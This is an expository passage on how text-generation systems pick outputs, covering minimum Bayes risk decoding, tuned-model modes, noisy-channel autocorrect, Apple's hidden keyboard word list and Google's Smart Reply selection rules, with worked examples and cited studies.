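In the position paper *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, Eikema (2024) considers both of these general explanations incomplete. Eikema objects to the information hypothesis because grammar-correction models have good modes, which shows that a language model can have one. Human language may well have an untypical mode, but this would not show that a model trained on well-chosen data must have a bad one. As evidence against the noise explanation, Eikema cites an experiment in which the model scored the empty text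 above human translations even though the training data contained no empty translations. The noise explanation also assumes many observed outputs for each input, but real training data typically have only one.

Eikema's explanation starts from this shortage. Because most inputs appear in the training data once or never, a model has to pool what it learned from similar inputs, some of which are similar only on the surface. For example, a reply model might treat a dinner invitation and a request to work late as the same kind of message and give both the same mixture of replies. Pooling spreads probability over more texts, so each gets less, and a little noise or a quirk of training can then make a bad one the most probable. This is model error, but it comes with the ability to handle new inputs. Eikema offers the idea as a hypothesis and did not test it. It is compatible with the other two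 explanations, and different tasks could have different causes.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

If the problem is that each wording competes alone, a system can let similar wordings support each other. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the text with the highest expected similarity to the other texts the model might produce:

y* = argmaxₕ Σᵧ P(y | x) u(h, y)

Here h is a candidate, y ranges over everything the model might write in response to x, and u(h, y) measures how similar h and y are. The name comes from decision theory, where risk means expected loss. Minimising the loss is the same as maximising the similarity.

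The result depends on u. The table applies three measures to the replies above.

| Reply | Probability | Shared words | Same meaning | Same meaning, "Maybe" close to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Each of the four refusals | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| "Maybe" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.73 |

The first measure counts words in common. No two of these replies share a word, so each reply's score is its own probability, and "Yes" wins. The second gives 1 to two texts with the same meaning and 0 otherwise. Each refusal's score is then the combined probability of all four refusals, so the system declines. The third is the same as the second, except that it gives 0.7 to "Maybe" paired with any other reply. "Maybe" then wins, although the model gives it the lowest probability. Eikema and Aziz point out that choosing the most probable text is also a case of this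 method, with a measure that gives 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise.

Compromises like "Maybe" occur with real measures too. In *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025) describe a customer whose router keeps dropping its connection. The instructions ask for either a list of steps to fix it or an email requesting a replacement, but the standard method picked a reply that mixed the two. They also built 3,000 sets of candidate texts of different types, such as questions and offers. The text the method chose was the best of its own type in only 36% of sets with one common similarity measure and 48% with another. Because they mixed the types on purpose, these figures don't show how often ordinary replies go wrong. Three adjustments that give more weight to texts of the same type improved the results, and raised the win rate against GPT-4o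 on a conversation benchmark by up to 13.7 percentage points.

The other drawback is that this method is too slow for a keyboard. The exact version sums over every possible text and also searches every possible text for the best candidate, so *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) calls it "doubly intractable". In practice, a system draws a sample of texts and compares each with all the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sample size, so 30 texts need about 900 comparisons in addition to the 30 runs that produce them.

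The first results in translation were mixed. Eikema and Aziz used 30 draws and METEOR as the similarity measure. On the test texts, the method scored higher than beam search with Sinhala and Nepali (26.0 against 24.3) but lower with German (34.4 against 37.1). They also used METEOR to judge the results, which gives the method an advantage.

Some tasks allow a version of minimum Bayes risk decoding that takes less computation. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* explains that taking a majority vote among several answers to a mathematics problem is minimum Bayes risk decoding with an exact-match measure on the final answer. The vote works because a number can usually be written in one standard form, so its probability isn't split across different wordings. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) extends this by converting each response into a structure suited to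 the task and computing the best answer in that structure. For many such structures, computation grows linearly with the number of responses. A casual message has no obvious structure of this kind, though a reply to an invitation could be reduced to "accepts" or "declines".

### Instruction-tuned models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that their developers trained only to predict or translate text. Chat assistants go through further training on instructions and sample responses, and often on human preferences. This changes what their probabilities mean. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the standard formula for a model trained on preferences:

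q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y) / β)

In this formula, p(y) is the text's probability before preference training, r(y) is a reward that predicts how much people will like the text, and β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The new model's mode is therefore the text with the best combination of p(y) and r(y). In the reply example, a refusal at 0.15 would overtake "Yes" at 0.30 if its reward were more than 0.69β higher. Tan and colleagues show that, across large samples from such a model, higher average reward goes with lower average probability under the old model. Older findings about "the most probable text" concern p, so they do not carry over directly to q.

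Direct evidence about the modes, or most probable outputs, of tuned models is limited. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the modes of three versions of LLaMA-7B, a fairly small model from 2023. The mode was empty for 70.7% of prompts with the original model, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions tuned on instructions. These prompts were generally the more open-ended ones. The tuned versions still had other faults. One version's mode was a marker meaning "no output" for 46 of 1,000 prompts, and the other's was often a piece of the prompt. These results suggest that tuning reduces the problem without removing it, but they are weak evidence about models many times larger and three years newer.

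Pipis and colleagues report that loops like the repetition Holtzman and colleagues measured became rarer as models grew and instruction data improved, then returned with reasoning models.

Tuned models also seem to produce less varied text. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examines this loss of diversity in story writing with small models and proposes a decoding method to restore some of it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures how far repeated outputs were from a target distribution, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.20 and its instruction-tuned version scored 0.54. The tuned Llama and Mistral models also did worse than the originals, though by less, and even the original models did not match the target reliably.

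Less variety could help or hurt. If a model settles on one wording for each meaning, the split across wordings matters less and the most probable text becomes more representative. But the model may also settle on one meaning. If it writes "Yes" in 29 of 30 draws when most people in the user's position would decline, the sample contains almost no refusals, so minimum Bayes risk decoding will choose "Yes" too. The studies of diversity did not test this with replies, so how often it happens is unknown.

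For simple requests, greedy decoding may now be good enough. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found no sign that greedy decoding missed a better answer on one simple task. In another experiment, models using greedy decoding often failed to follow length instructions and left out parts of a request, although they could write longer answers when asked for detail. The paper suggests that training had rewarded brevity, which a better search would not fix.

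Searching harder for probable text still doesn't seem to help tuned models. *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) compared decoding methods on five Llama-2 and Llama-3 chat models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, beam search with a beam of 10 scored 0.5 percentage points below greedy decoding on average. Minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several candidates, 30 in this test, and picks the one most similar to the rest. It scored 3.6 points above greedy decoding when a second language model rated the similarity, and 1.3 points above with a simple count of shared words. It scored 1.4 points below with a measure based on embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers. Wu and colleagues suspect that this measure missed fine differences between similar answers.

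The researchers then used the method to choose training examples instead of final answers. After this training, the models generally did as well with greedy decoding as the original models had with minimum Bayes risk decoding, and sometimes better. The computationally intensive comparisons took place once, during training, and users got the faster greedy decoding.

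## How autocorrect decides which word was meant

Unlike a text generator, autocorrect can use the user's attempt at typing a word as evidence of which word was meant. The taps are unreliable because the keys are small compared with fingertips. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (2017) puts the error rate at 8 to 9% per letter. If errors were independent, a rate of 8% would put at least one wrong letter in about 28% of four-letter words.

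A keyboard's decoder is the software that works out which words a series of taps stands for. It searches for the highest-scoring text, as greedy decoding and beam search do, but its score also includes how well the text fits the taps.

### The noisy-channel rule

Most decoders treat the taps as a distorted copy of the word the user had in mind, as if the word had come over a bad telephone line. Information theory calls this a noisy channel. The decoder chooses the word

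w* = argmax P(taps | w) × P(w | context)

where w ranges over the candidate words. P(taps | w) is the probability that someone who meant w would tap in these places. P(w | context) is the language model's probability for the word, given the text before it. *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input* (2022) gets to this product through Bayes' rule. If the taps depend only on the intended word, the product is proportional to the probability that the user meant w. The same rule covers swipe typing, in which the user draws a line through the letters and the keyboard samples points along it.

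The tap probability comes from a spatial model. *VelociTap* (Vertanen, Memmi and colleagues, 2015) describes an experimental phone keyboard that centres a two-dimensional bell curve on each key. If the curve's standard deviation is half the width of a key, a tap in the middle of T is about 7.4 times as probable for someone aiming at T as for someone aiming at the neighbouring Y. A tap on the border between them is equally probable for both, so the choice between them depends on the language model. The keyboard combines these values over all the taps, and it can also insert a missing letter or ignore an extra tap, at a penalty.

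In this hypothetical example, a user means "tour" and types it accurately. The general rates below are the language model's probabilities for an average person. The last two columns are for a user who writes "tour" ten times as often as average.

| Word | P(taps given word) | General rate | Score | This user's rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tour | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
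| your | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

With the general rates, "your" scores 0.002 and "tour" scores 0.0008. The taps are 8 times as likely if the user meant "tour", but the language model gives "your" 20 times the probability of "tour". If these are the only two candidates, the keyboard estimates a 71% chance that the user meant "your".

*Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (2024) describes the same problem of a strong language model overruling an accurate tap, and tries two safeguards. One exempts taps close to the centre of a key from the spatial model. The other considers only keys about as close to the touch as the neighbouring keys, which in one example reduces the candidates from 28 to 7. The second safeguard would not prevent "tour" from being changed, because Y is next to T. The first might, if the user's tap was well centred.

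Developers can also change how much the language model counts. VelociTap multiplies the logarithm of the language model's probability by a scaling factor before adding the logarithm of the tap probability. A factor of 1 makes "your" the top choice, while any factor below about 0.69 makes it "tour". Vertanen and colleagues tuned their factors on sentences that they and a few other people had typed, so the relative weight of the taps and the language model reflected how a small group typed.

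A weaker language model would make other errors more common. In a pilot study, 45 people typed short sentences on a phone that gave no feedback. Choosing the key nearest to each tap got 20.2% of characters wrong, compared with 4.7% for VelociTap. *KeySense* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that a strong language model can make it practical to type from memory on a keyboard without visible key borders.

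### Rare words and personalisation

For the user who writes "tour" ten times as often as average, the word's score rises to 0.008, four times that of "your", so the keyboard leaves it unchanged. Any rate for "tour" above 0.0025 would be enough. The original mistake was a model error for this user, even though the general rates may be accurate for the population.

Personalisation replaces some general probabilities with estimates for one user. According to Tang, keyboards keep a short-term cache of words the user recently typed and a long-term dictionary of words the user has explicitly accepted. Zhai's *A guided tour of my recent papers on keyboard research* describes a 2015 simulation, based on Enron emails, that measured how many more errors a keyboard could correct by blending a general language model with one learned from the user's own writing.

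The spatial model can adapt too. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, centered its bell curves on points its developers had chosen to match expected typing. *Spatial model personalization in Gboard* (2022) reports user studies in which people's taps did not match those points, and the patterns varied from person to person. Someone who regularly hits the right-hand edge of T when typing "tour" gives "your" more support than they intend.

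Without personalisation, the rule serves people worst when their words are rare in the training data, most clearly when those words are names. Suppose the taps that spell "Priya" have a probability of 0.8 if the user meant "Priya" and 0.01 if the user meant "Prius", which would take two slips onto neighbouring keys (these numbers are invented). Autocorrect then keeps the name only if the language model rates "Prius" less than 80 times as probable as "Priya". A shorter name that is one slip away from a common word would be replaced at a much lower ratio. In Britain, people whose phones kept changing their names started a campaign called "I am not a typo".

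Dialect speakers have the same difficulty. Tang cites a 2025 study in which speakers of African American Vernacular English described typing the way they speak as an uphill battle with AI writing tools. People who mix languages face a further problem. After several English words, the French "toi" has a low probability, and "too" is one neighbouring key away. In the interviews reported in *Auto-Cucumber* (Alharbi and Stuerzlinger, 2022), many of the 20 participants mentioned mistakes when they used several languages on one keyboard, and surnames were among the words they found hardest to get right.

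Personalisation also takes time, so a new user's first few attempts at a rare word may still go wrong. It could even reinforce the error, because if the user doesn't notice that "tour" has become "your", the keyboard may record another use of "your". Some of Alharbi and Stuerzlinger's participants with newer phones complained instead that their keyboards had quickly learned slang and swear words and then offered them where they were unwelcome.

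### Committing at every space

Many keyboards decode greedily word by word, choosing each word as soon as the user presses the space key. *PhraseFlow* (Zhang and Zhai, 2021) gives the example of a user who types "he loces". The keyboard may correct this to "he loves", but if the next words are "in Paris", the user probably meant "lives".

In Zhang and Zhai's examples, Gboard turned "stidf penalty" into "stuff penalty", while their own keyboard, which waited for the second word, produced "stiff penalty". Gboard also treated every press of the space key as certain. A user who hit space instead of "n" in "international" got "inter" followed by "ational", because the decoder had already discarded the taps for "inter" when the rest arrived.

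A keyboard can avoid this by waiting for more words before it commits. VelociTap waits for the whole sentence. In a comparison with 24 people, it got 1.8% of characters wrong, and Google's keyboard got 5.2% wrong. This difference is little evidence about greedy decoding, because participants were supposed to enter whole sentences on both keyboards. Google's keyboard sometimes did no decoding or decoded more than once because people had pressed space repeatedly, and without those sentences its error rate was 2.8%. VelociTap also ran on a powerful server, while Google's ran on the phone.

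Two later studies better isolate the effect of the amount of text. In *The Impact of Word, Multiple Word, and Sentence Input on Virtual Keyboard*, Vertanen, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) had 24 people type on a smartwatch one word, two words or a whole sentence at a time, without correcting errors afterwards. The researchers then ran recorded taps through other versions of the decoder. Zhang and Zhai modified Gboard's decoder and replayed messages totalling 4,955 words that 12 people had composed. They later had another 12 people copy phrases with both the original and the modified keyboard.

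| Test | Errors counted | One word at a time | Several words or a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch, live typing | characters | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Watch, same taps, larger language models and wider search | characters | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Watch, recorded words joined, spaces known | characters | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Watch, recorded words joined, spaces guessed | characters | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Phone, replayed messages | words | 7.76% | 6.47% |
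| Phone, copied phrases | words | 5.2% | 4.2% |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. Vertanen and colleagues attribute the higher error rate for sentences to the watch's limited search. Widening the beam while keeping the same small language models reduced search errors and cut the error rate for sentences from 3.9% to 2.3%, but barely changed the rate for single words. An even wider beam took about ten times as long as this moderate one and brought no further gain. In translation, by contrast, exact search often returned an empty output. A keyboard is better protected against this because an empty text is a very poor match for twenty taps.

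Spaces tell the decoder where words begin and end. When it had to infer them, the added difficulty cancelled out the benefit of having more words as context. In an experiment with VelociTap, the error rate was 6.6% when people left out spaces and 1.1% when they used the space key. Retuning the decoder and widening its search later removed most of this gap. Zhang and Zhai's keyboard treats a press of the space key as a probable space rather than a certain one, so it can correct "inter ational" to "international".

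Most of the benefit seems to come from a small amount of extra context. When Vertanen and colleagues limited how many previous characters VelociTap could change, allowing more than five, roughly the length of a word, helped little. They concluded that keyboards that correct only the last word are nearly as accurate as those that decode the whole sentence. In Zhang and Zhai's first simulations, committing after every second, third, fourth or fifth space gave almost identical error rates, between 7.03% and 7.14%. The 6.47% in the table comes from a later version that commits at every second space.

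Waiting also changes what users see. Zhang and Zhai's first version left the raw text on screen until the keyboard committed its corrections, and in a pilot with six people, typing speed fell from 52.3 to 43.5 words per minute. Participants hesitated over errors that the keyboard was about to fix. The second version displayed its provisional corrections immediately, and speed returned to Gboard's level. Even then, participants corrected 30 words by hand that the keyboard would have fixed. A failed correction also took more work to repair, since the user had to move the cursor back several words.

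Before this study, Gboard and the iPhone keyboard had adopted a compromise in which they can revise the one word before the current one if the decoder is confident enough. More context helps only if it distinguishes the candidates. "Tour guide is here" and "Your guide is here" are both ordinary messages, so decoding the whole sentence might not produce "Tour" for a user who meant it.

### When to replace a word

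The noisy-channel rule produces a best candidate. The keyboard then replaces what the user typed with that candidate, offers it in the suggestion bar, or does nothing.

Let p be the probability that the candidate is the intended word, and suppose that otherwise the user meant exactly what they typed. Let C be the cost of changing a correct word and c the cost of leaving a mistake in place. Replacement has the lower expected cost when

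p > C / (C + c)

If changing a correct word is as bad as leaving a typo, the threshold is 0.5, and "your", at 71%, replaces "tour". If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8 and "tour" stays. As in minimum Bayes risk decoding, the best action depends on how bad each mistake is as well as on the probabilities. Always replacing the typed word with the highest-scoring one treats both mistakes as equally bad.

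The 2017 decoder paper gives the example of a keyboard that changes "you're far" to "you're fat", because R is next to T and the language model may rate the second phrase as more likely. To make its corrections less aggressive, the decoder also scores the letters as typed, using a model of letter sequences. This model can assign some probability to an unfamiliar but plausible name that is missing from the word list. The paper links this caution to users being more annoyed when a keyboard "auto-corrupts" a word they typed correctly.

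A wrong silent replacement also does more harm than a wrong suggestion, because the user has to notice and undo it. A user who types "tour" can ignore a suggestion of "your", and the word is sent as typed. But people who are looking at the keys often don't notice a replacement, and the recipient then has more trouble detecting the wrong word than a typo. A reader who gets "tpur guide is here" can see that something is wrong and probably guess the word, but has no reason to suspect an error in "Your guide is here".

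The smartwatch study has some evidence of how hard such errors are to notice. Vertanen and colleagues asked nine crowd workers to correct finished messages without seeing the sentences that participants had been copying. Based on those corrections, the error rate was 1.1%, but the true rate was 2.6%. The researchers suspect that workers either missed errors or changed them to similar words that the writer hadn't meant.

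Most of the everyday stories in Alharbi and Stuerzlinger's study involve real words. One participant's keyboard changed "dear" to "dead" in good wishes to a family group, and another's replaced someone's surname with a slang word. A participant's friend had to explain himself at length to his wife after autocorrect turned his message to her into "an entirely different text". These are recollections, so they show what kind of damage can occur but not how often.

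The same study tested how people react to different failure rates. Participants copied phrases either without autocorrect or with a version that had access to the target text and was set to fail 0%, 10% or 20% of the time. The version that never failed caused the least frustration, and the 20% version and no autocorrect caused the most. Only five people used each version and nobody received their messages, so the study can't measure the harm done when a message conveys the wrong meaning. It does suggest why people keep autocorrect switched on despite its mistakes.

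Some keyboards let users adjust the threshold. Google's keyboard had a "very aggressive" setting in 2015, which Vertanen and colleagues used in their comparison. But most of Alharbi and Stuerzlinger's participants did not know how to switch autocorrect off, and many wanted a button for it on the keyboard. Users could also indicate their certainty while they type, for example by pressing firmly on the T when they mean "tour". Vertanen and colleagues describe earlier work in which a harder press made the decoder give that key more weight, which reduced errors.

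### Checking corrections against the conversation

When a user sends a message containing a wrong autocorrection, the conversation that follows may reveal the mistake. *Autonomous Self-Assessment of Autocorrections* (Baldwin and Chai, 2012) gives the example of someone who tries to ask "Whatcha doing tonight?" and sends "Euthanasia doing tonight?" The recipient replies "Euthanasia?!" and the sender blames the phone. Baldwin and Chai wanted keyboards to learn from such exchanges automatically.

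The test data included 635 conversations from a website where people post autocorrect mistakes, excluding ones that looked fake, and, for comparison, 554 error-free snippets of ordinary text conversations. A classifier checked for signs of confusion, such as repeated question marks or the recipient repeating the odd word. It also checked for signs of clarification, such as an asterisk, "I meant" or a one-word message, and used the order in which all these signs appeared.

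When the classifier flagged a correction as wrong, it was right 86.1% of the time, and it found 75.1% of the wrong corrections. A second program tried to identify the intended word from the later messages. On conversations already known to contain a mistake, its most inclusive setting found 89.2% of the intended words, and 86.9% of its answers were right.

These results are probably too optimistic for daily use, as Baldwin and Chai warn. About half of their test cases contained a mistake, whereas most real corrections are presumably right. They estimated that with a more realistic mix of nine correct cases for every mistake, the combined system could recover only 13% of the mistakes while keeping at least 90% of its answers right. They argue that this could still be useful, because a keyboard can keep collecting examples for months.

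The choice of website matters more for meaning. People post mistakes that are funny or shocking, and recipients are likely to question those. If Priya's manager reads "Your guide is here" and goes out to meet a guide, nobody writes "I meant" to correct the message. A keyboard that learned only from corrected mistakes would learn to avoid "euthanasia" but might never learn that "your" can be a mistake.

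### The iPhone complaints of 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 and 2026, iPhone users complained that their keyboards were producing wrong words, and many blamed autocorrect. Apple said autocorrect did not cause the fault in one viral video. Its iOS 26.4 update later addressed a problem with dropped characters.

Some errors occur before the decoder applies the noisy-channel rule. If a keyboard fails to register the first letter of "tour", the decoder receives "our" and correctly keeps it, because it is a common word that perfectly matches the remaining taps. The result looks like a bad correction to the user, but neither a better language model nor a higher threshold for replacement would help much.

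Typing the same text again with autocorrect off can partly separate input errors from decoder errors. Letters that are still missing suggest a problem with the input, while whole words that change only when autocorrect is on suggest a problem with the decoder. We therefore can't tell from the complaints alone how often autocorrect chose badly, or whether its score was at fault when it did.

### Words the keyboard will not choose

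So far, the intended word has always been among the candidates. Companies also exclude some words on purpose. If A is the set of permitted words, the rule becomes

w* = argmax P(taps | w) × P(w | context), for w in A

Suppose the word the user meant has a score of 0.004 and the next best word has 0.0001 (both numbers are invented). Autocorrect would normally choose the first, which scores 40 times higher. But if the user's word isn't in A, autocorrect chooses the second, however poorly it fits. Gmail applies the same kind of restriction when it removes suggestions with gendered pronouns.

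In the best-known example, iPhones for years changed a common swear word into "duck" or "ducking". Tang notes that Apple fixed this with iOS 17 in 2023. D is next to F, so "ducking" fits the taps fairly well. If the keyboard is not allowed to choose the swear word, it can treat even perfect typing as a misspelling, and learning how often people swear would not help.

A November 2026 Reuters report, carried by the Hindustan Times as *Apple's autocomplete restrictions include 'Dictator Trump' and 'Sleepy Joe,' researcher finds*, describes a much larger set of restrictions. According to the report, the researcher Derik Kauffman found an undisclosed list in the iPhone's operating system of words and phrases that the keyboard will mostly not suggest or accept by swiping. He had noticed that the keyboard had trouble recognizing "bad boy" and "white man" when swiped, but not "bad girl" or "black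 man", and used AI coding tools to look for the reason.

Kauffman conservatively estimates that the list has about 100,000 entries, not counting Chinese characters, though he said there were different ways to count them. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said he had recovered the list independently and that the two versions matched almost perfectly. Most entries are vulgar or offensive or concern drugs, sex or violence. Others are political, including "Tibetan independence" and "right wing conspiracy". Meduza's *Apple blocked swipe-typing for 100,000 words and phrases* (2026) reports that the list covers nearly 30 languages and has 637 entries in Russian, including "lazy journalist" and "cheap pop music".

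Reuters tried a small number of the phrases on an iPhone. All were difficult to swipe or missing from the suggestions:

| Phrase | What the keyboard produced |
|---|---|
| white man | white mean |
| United Ireland | United Iceland (often) |
| Tibetan independence | Tibetan independences (often) |
| Sleepy Joe | Sleepy hope |
| read gay smut | Read gay Smit |

Swiping is imprecise, so a single wrong word would prove little. But clumsy swiping is an unlikely explanation here, because "red man", "blue man" and "read smut" worked without difficulty. The restriction does not seem absolute, since Reuters could swipe "Dictator Trump", though with a lowercase "t" in "trump", while the suggestion bar offered "dictator trumps".

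The list affects suggestions and swiping differently. If the keyboard never suggests "United Ireland", the user loses a shortcut but can still type the phrase. A user who swipes it has already indicated which words they mean, and the keyboard replaces them with the name of a different country, which is an objective mismatch by design. Comparing the winning word with the one it displaced would reveal the problem. If the gap between the two is large, the keyboard could ask the user to tap out the word instead of inserting a substitute.

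Apple did not comment directly on the list's size or content, or on why it included political phrases. It said that its keyboard avoids suggestions that might be inappropriate or offensive, and users can always type specific words and override any prediction. Meduza notes that tapping each letter still works.

There is a reasonable case for such a list. An obscene or inflammatory phrase that a user never meant to send can do more harm than a missing shortcut, and with hundreds of millions of users, even rare accidents affect many people. In the threshold above, C is very high for these phrases, so a keyboard should require strong evidence before producing one. This argument is strongest for unprompted suggestions and weaker for swiping, where the user has supplied evidence. It also doesn't explain why "white man" needs more caution than "black man".

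Kauffman understood why Apple wants to prevent accidental obscenities, but he called the list "a very light-touch form of censorship" whose effect grows with Apple's scale. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also saw how the list could curb unwanted suggestions, but he objected to its secrecy. He said that users should know about the list and be able to customise it to some extent.

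## How email reply suggestions are chosen

Autocorrect uses the user's taps as evidence of the intended word. A system that suggests whole email replies has less evidence of what the user means, because it makes its suggestions before the user has typed anything. Google has described one such system, Smart Reply, in unusual detail. It launched in November 2015 in the email app Inbox by Gmail and offered up to three short replies below some incoming messages. A user could tap one, edit it if necessary and send it.

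### From an incoming email to three replies

Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*, describe the process:

1. A trigger model estimates the probability that the user will answer the message from a phone. If the estimate is too low, the system suggests nothing. About 11% of messages pass.
2. A language model reads the message, and the system searches a vetted list for the replies to which the model gives the highest probability.
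3. The system adjusts the scores and selects three replies to display.

The trigger model learned from past messages and whether people had answered them. Its inputs include the words of the message and whether the sender is in the user's address book. It predicts whether the user would reply at all, which is a separate task from scoring possible replies. A newsletter might include the question "Where do you want to go today?", which has several valid answers, but hardly anyone would send one.

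Google restricted the search to a list because a probable reply is not always fit to show. Real emails contain "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". The team built the list from a few million sentences common in users' emails. An algorithm grouped these by intent, such as thanking someone or saying one can't make it. It started with about 100 groups, each with a few example replies, and added more groups as it ran. Human raters then checked whether the top replies in each group belonged there.

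The search is a beam search that keeps a partial reply only if it begins a reply on the list. Its best reply matched the one found by scoring the entire list in 93% of cases at a width of 16 and 99% at a width of 128, so search errors can't explain much of what went wrong with the suggestions. The list also rules out the empty output that exact search often produced in translation.

### "I love you"

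An early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" as a reply to almost any email, according to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015). Miklós (2015), in a product announcement with the same title, adds that this was a common suggestion in the workplace when Google staff tested the feature.

Google Research concluded that the system was "doing exactly what we'd trained it to do", which was to generate likely responses. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so the prototype suggested them when the model's confidence was low. The problem is mainly the training objective, since a likely reply is not necessarily a useful one. Model error may also have contributed. People rarely answer a colleague's question about a meeting with "I love you", and a better model would have given that reply a very low probability. Stock phrases also have an advantage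 because each has only one usual wording, while the probability of agreeing to Tuesday is split among "Tuesday works", "Tuesday is fine" and many other phrasings.

Google's repair was to normalise each score by how common the reply is in general. The simplest version divides the probability of reply r given message m by the reply's overall probability:

score(r) = P(r | m) / P(r)

Suppose a colleague asks whether Tuesday works for a meeting (the numbers here are invented). "Thanks" has a probability of 0.05 both overall and given this message, so its ratio is 1. "Tuesday works" has a probability of only 0.001 overall but 0.02 given the message, so its ratio is 20 and it now ranks well above "Thanks".

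By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals P(m | r) / P(m). Since P(m) is the same for every reply to a given message, the ratio is highest for the reply that makes that message most probable. "Tuesday works" reveals much more about the email it answers than "Thanks", which reveals almost nothing.

The full ratio can overcorrect, because a very rare reply can get a high score even if it is unlikely given the message. Raising P(r) to a power between 0 and 1 before dividing weakens the adjustment. The table adds a rare reply to the example.

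| Reply | P(r \| m), no adjustment | P(r) | Score with power 0.5 | Score with power 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |
| "Tuesday works" | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 20 |
| "Tuesday, after yoga" | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.10 | 100 |

A different reply scores highest in each column. With the full ratio, the system would suggest a reply that one user in 10,000 would send. Google did not publish its exact formula. Google Research mentions "some measure" of the reply's prior probability, and Kannan and colleagues call the adjustment "light normalization", which suggests that it is weaker than the full ratio.

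Google's next version of the system had the opposite fault. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) replaced the language model with a faster one that learned to tell the real reply to an email from replies to other emails. Common replies often appeared among the wrong answers, so the model learned to score them lower and came to favour long, specific replies. For "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done".

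The researchers corrected this by adding a bonus for common replies:

final score = model score + α log P(r)

With the bonus, the suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". Users' click rate on suggestions rose from 67% to 88% of the original system's rate, and better training data and a change to the model later raised it to 104%. Google had to penalise common replies in one system and reward them in the next. Henderson and colleagues chose the size of the bonus, α, through live experiments with users, so the balance between general and specific replies depended on what people clicked.

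### Why the three best replies are not the best three

When Google generated the prototype's three most likely replies, it got sets such as "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." Each is a reasonable reply, but a user who is busy tomorrow can't use any of them.

Normalisation does not solve this problem. Kannan and colleagues list the top ten replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" before and after normalisation. It removed the generic "Yes!", as they intended, but it also removed "What time?", the only reply in the original top ten that wasn't an acceptance.

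The usefulness of a set depends on how many users would find a suitable reply in it. If a user is happy with any wording of the right answer, the value of a set S is the total probability of the intents it covers:

value(S) = Σ P(intent), over every intent that at least one reply in S expresses

The table gives invented probabilities for the same question about a meeting.

| Intent | Most probable wording | Its probability | All wordings together |
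|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | "Sure, I'll be there" | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Ask the time | "What time?" | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ask who is coming | "Who else is coming?" | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Decline | "Sorry, I can't" | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If the next two most probable replies, at 0.12 and 0.11, are also acceptances, the top three replies have a value of only 0.50. A third acceptance adds nothing to that value, even though it scores higher than "What time?".

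Smart Reply's solution was to allow only one reply per intent. The system goes down the ranked list and adds each reply to the set unless the set already has one with the same intent. This procedure is also greedy, but it chooses whole replies instead of tokens. In the example, it picks "Sure, I'll be there", "What time?" and "Who else is coming?", with a value of 0.64.

The best set would replace "Who else is coming?" with "Sorry, I can't", giving a value of 0.88. The greedy rule doesn't find this set because it ranks intents by their single best wording, and the probability of declining is split across many wordings. Smart Reply already grouped its replies by intent, so Google could have ranked the intents by their total probability instead. Kannan and colleagues do not mention trying this.

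The rule also depends on the quality of the groups. In their example, the final set for the meeting question was "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow". The first two appear to come from different groups, but they mean the same thing as answers to this question.

### The shortage of refusals

The refusal is in that set because of a separate rule. The model strongly favoured positive replies and typically gave low scores to replies such as "I can't make it". Kannan and colleagues suggest that positive replies may be more common in email, and that people who decline may prefer less direct wording.

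Google's system therefore runs a second search, among negative replies only, if the top two replies include a clearly positive one and none of the top three is negative. It puts the best negative reply in third place. A similar rule adds a positive reply when all the others are negative. In the invented example, the first rule replaces "Who else is coming?" with "Sorry, I can't", which produces the best set.

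The rule applies no matter how likely the user is to decline, so it can displace a reply that more people would want. Google accepted this to give users "a real choice". It was deciding what users should be able to say easily, and it could not have based that decision on the model's probabilities.

Other products also had few negative suggestions. Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues (2021), in *I Can't Reply with That*, cite a small study of Allo, a Google messaging app, in which 43.8% of reply suggestions were positive and 3.95% were negative. They also examined 2.8 million sets of three suggestions from Microsoft's Outlook. The suggestions Outlook displayed were shorter and more positive than those on the list it chose from. The ones users clicked were shorter and more positive still, but by a smaller margin. Most of the skew in these data therefore arose before users chose.

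### Clicks as evidence

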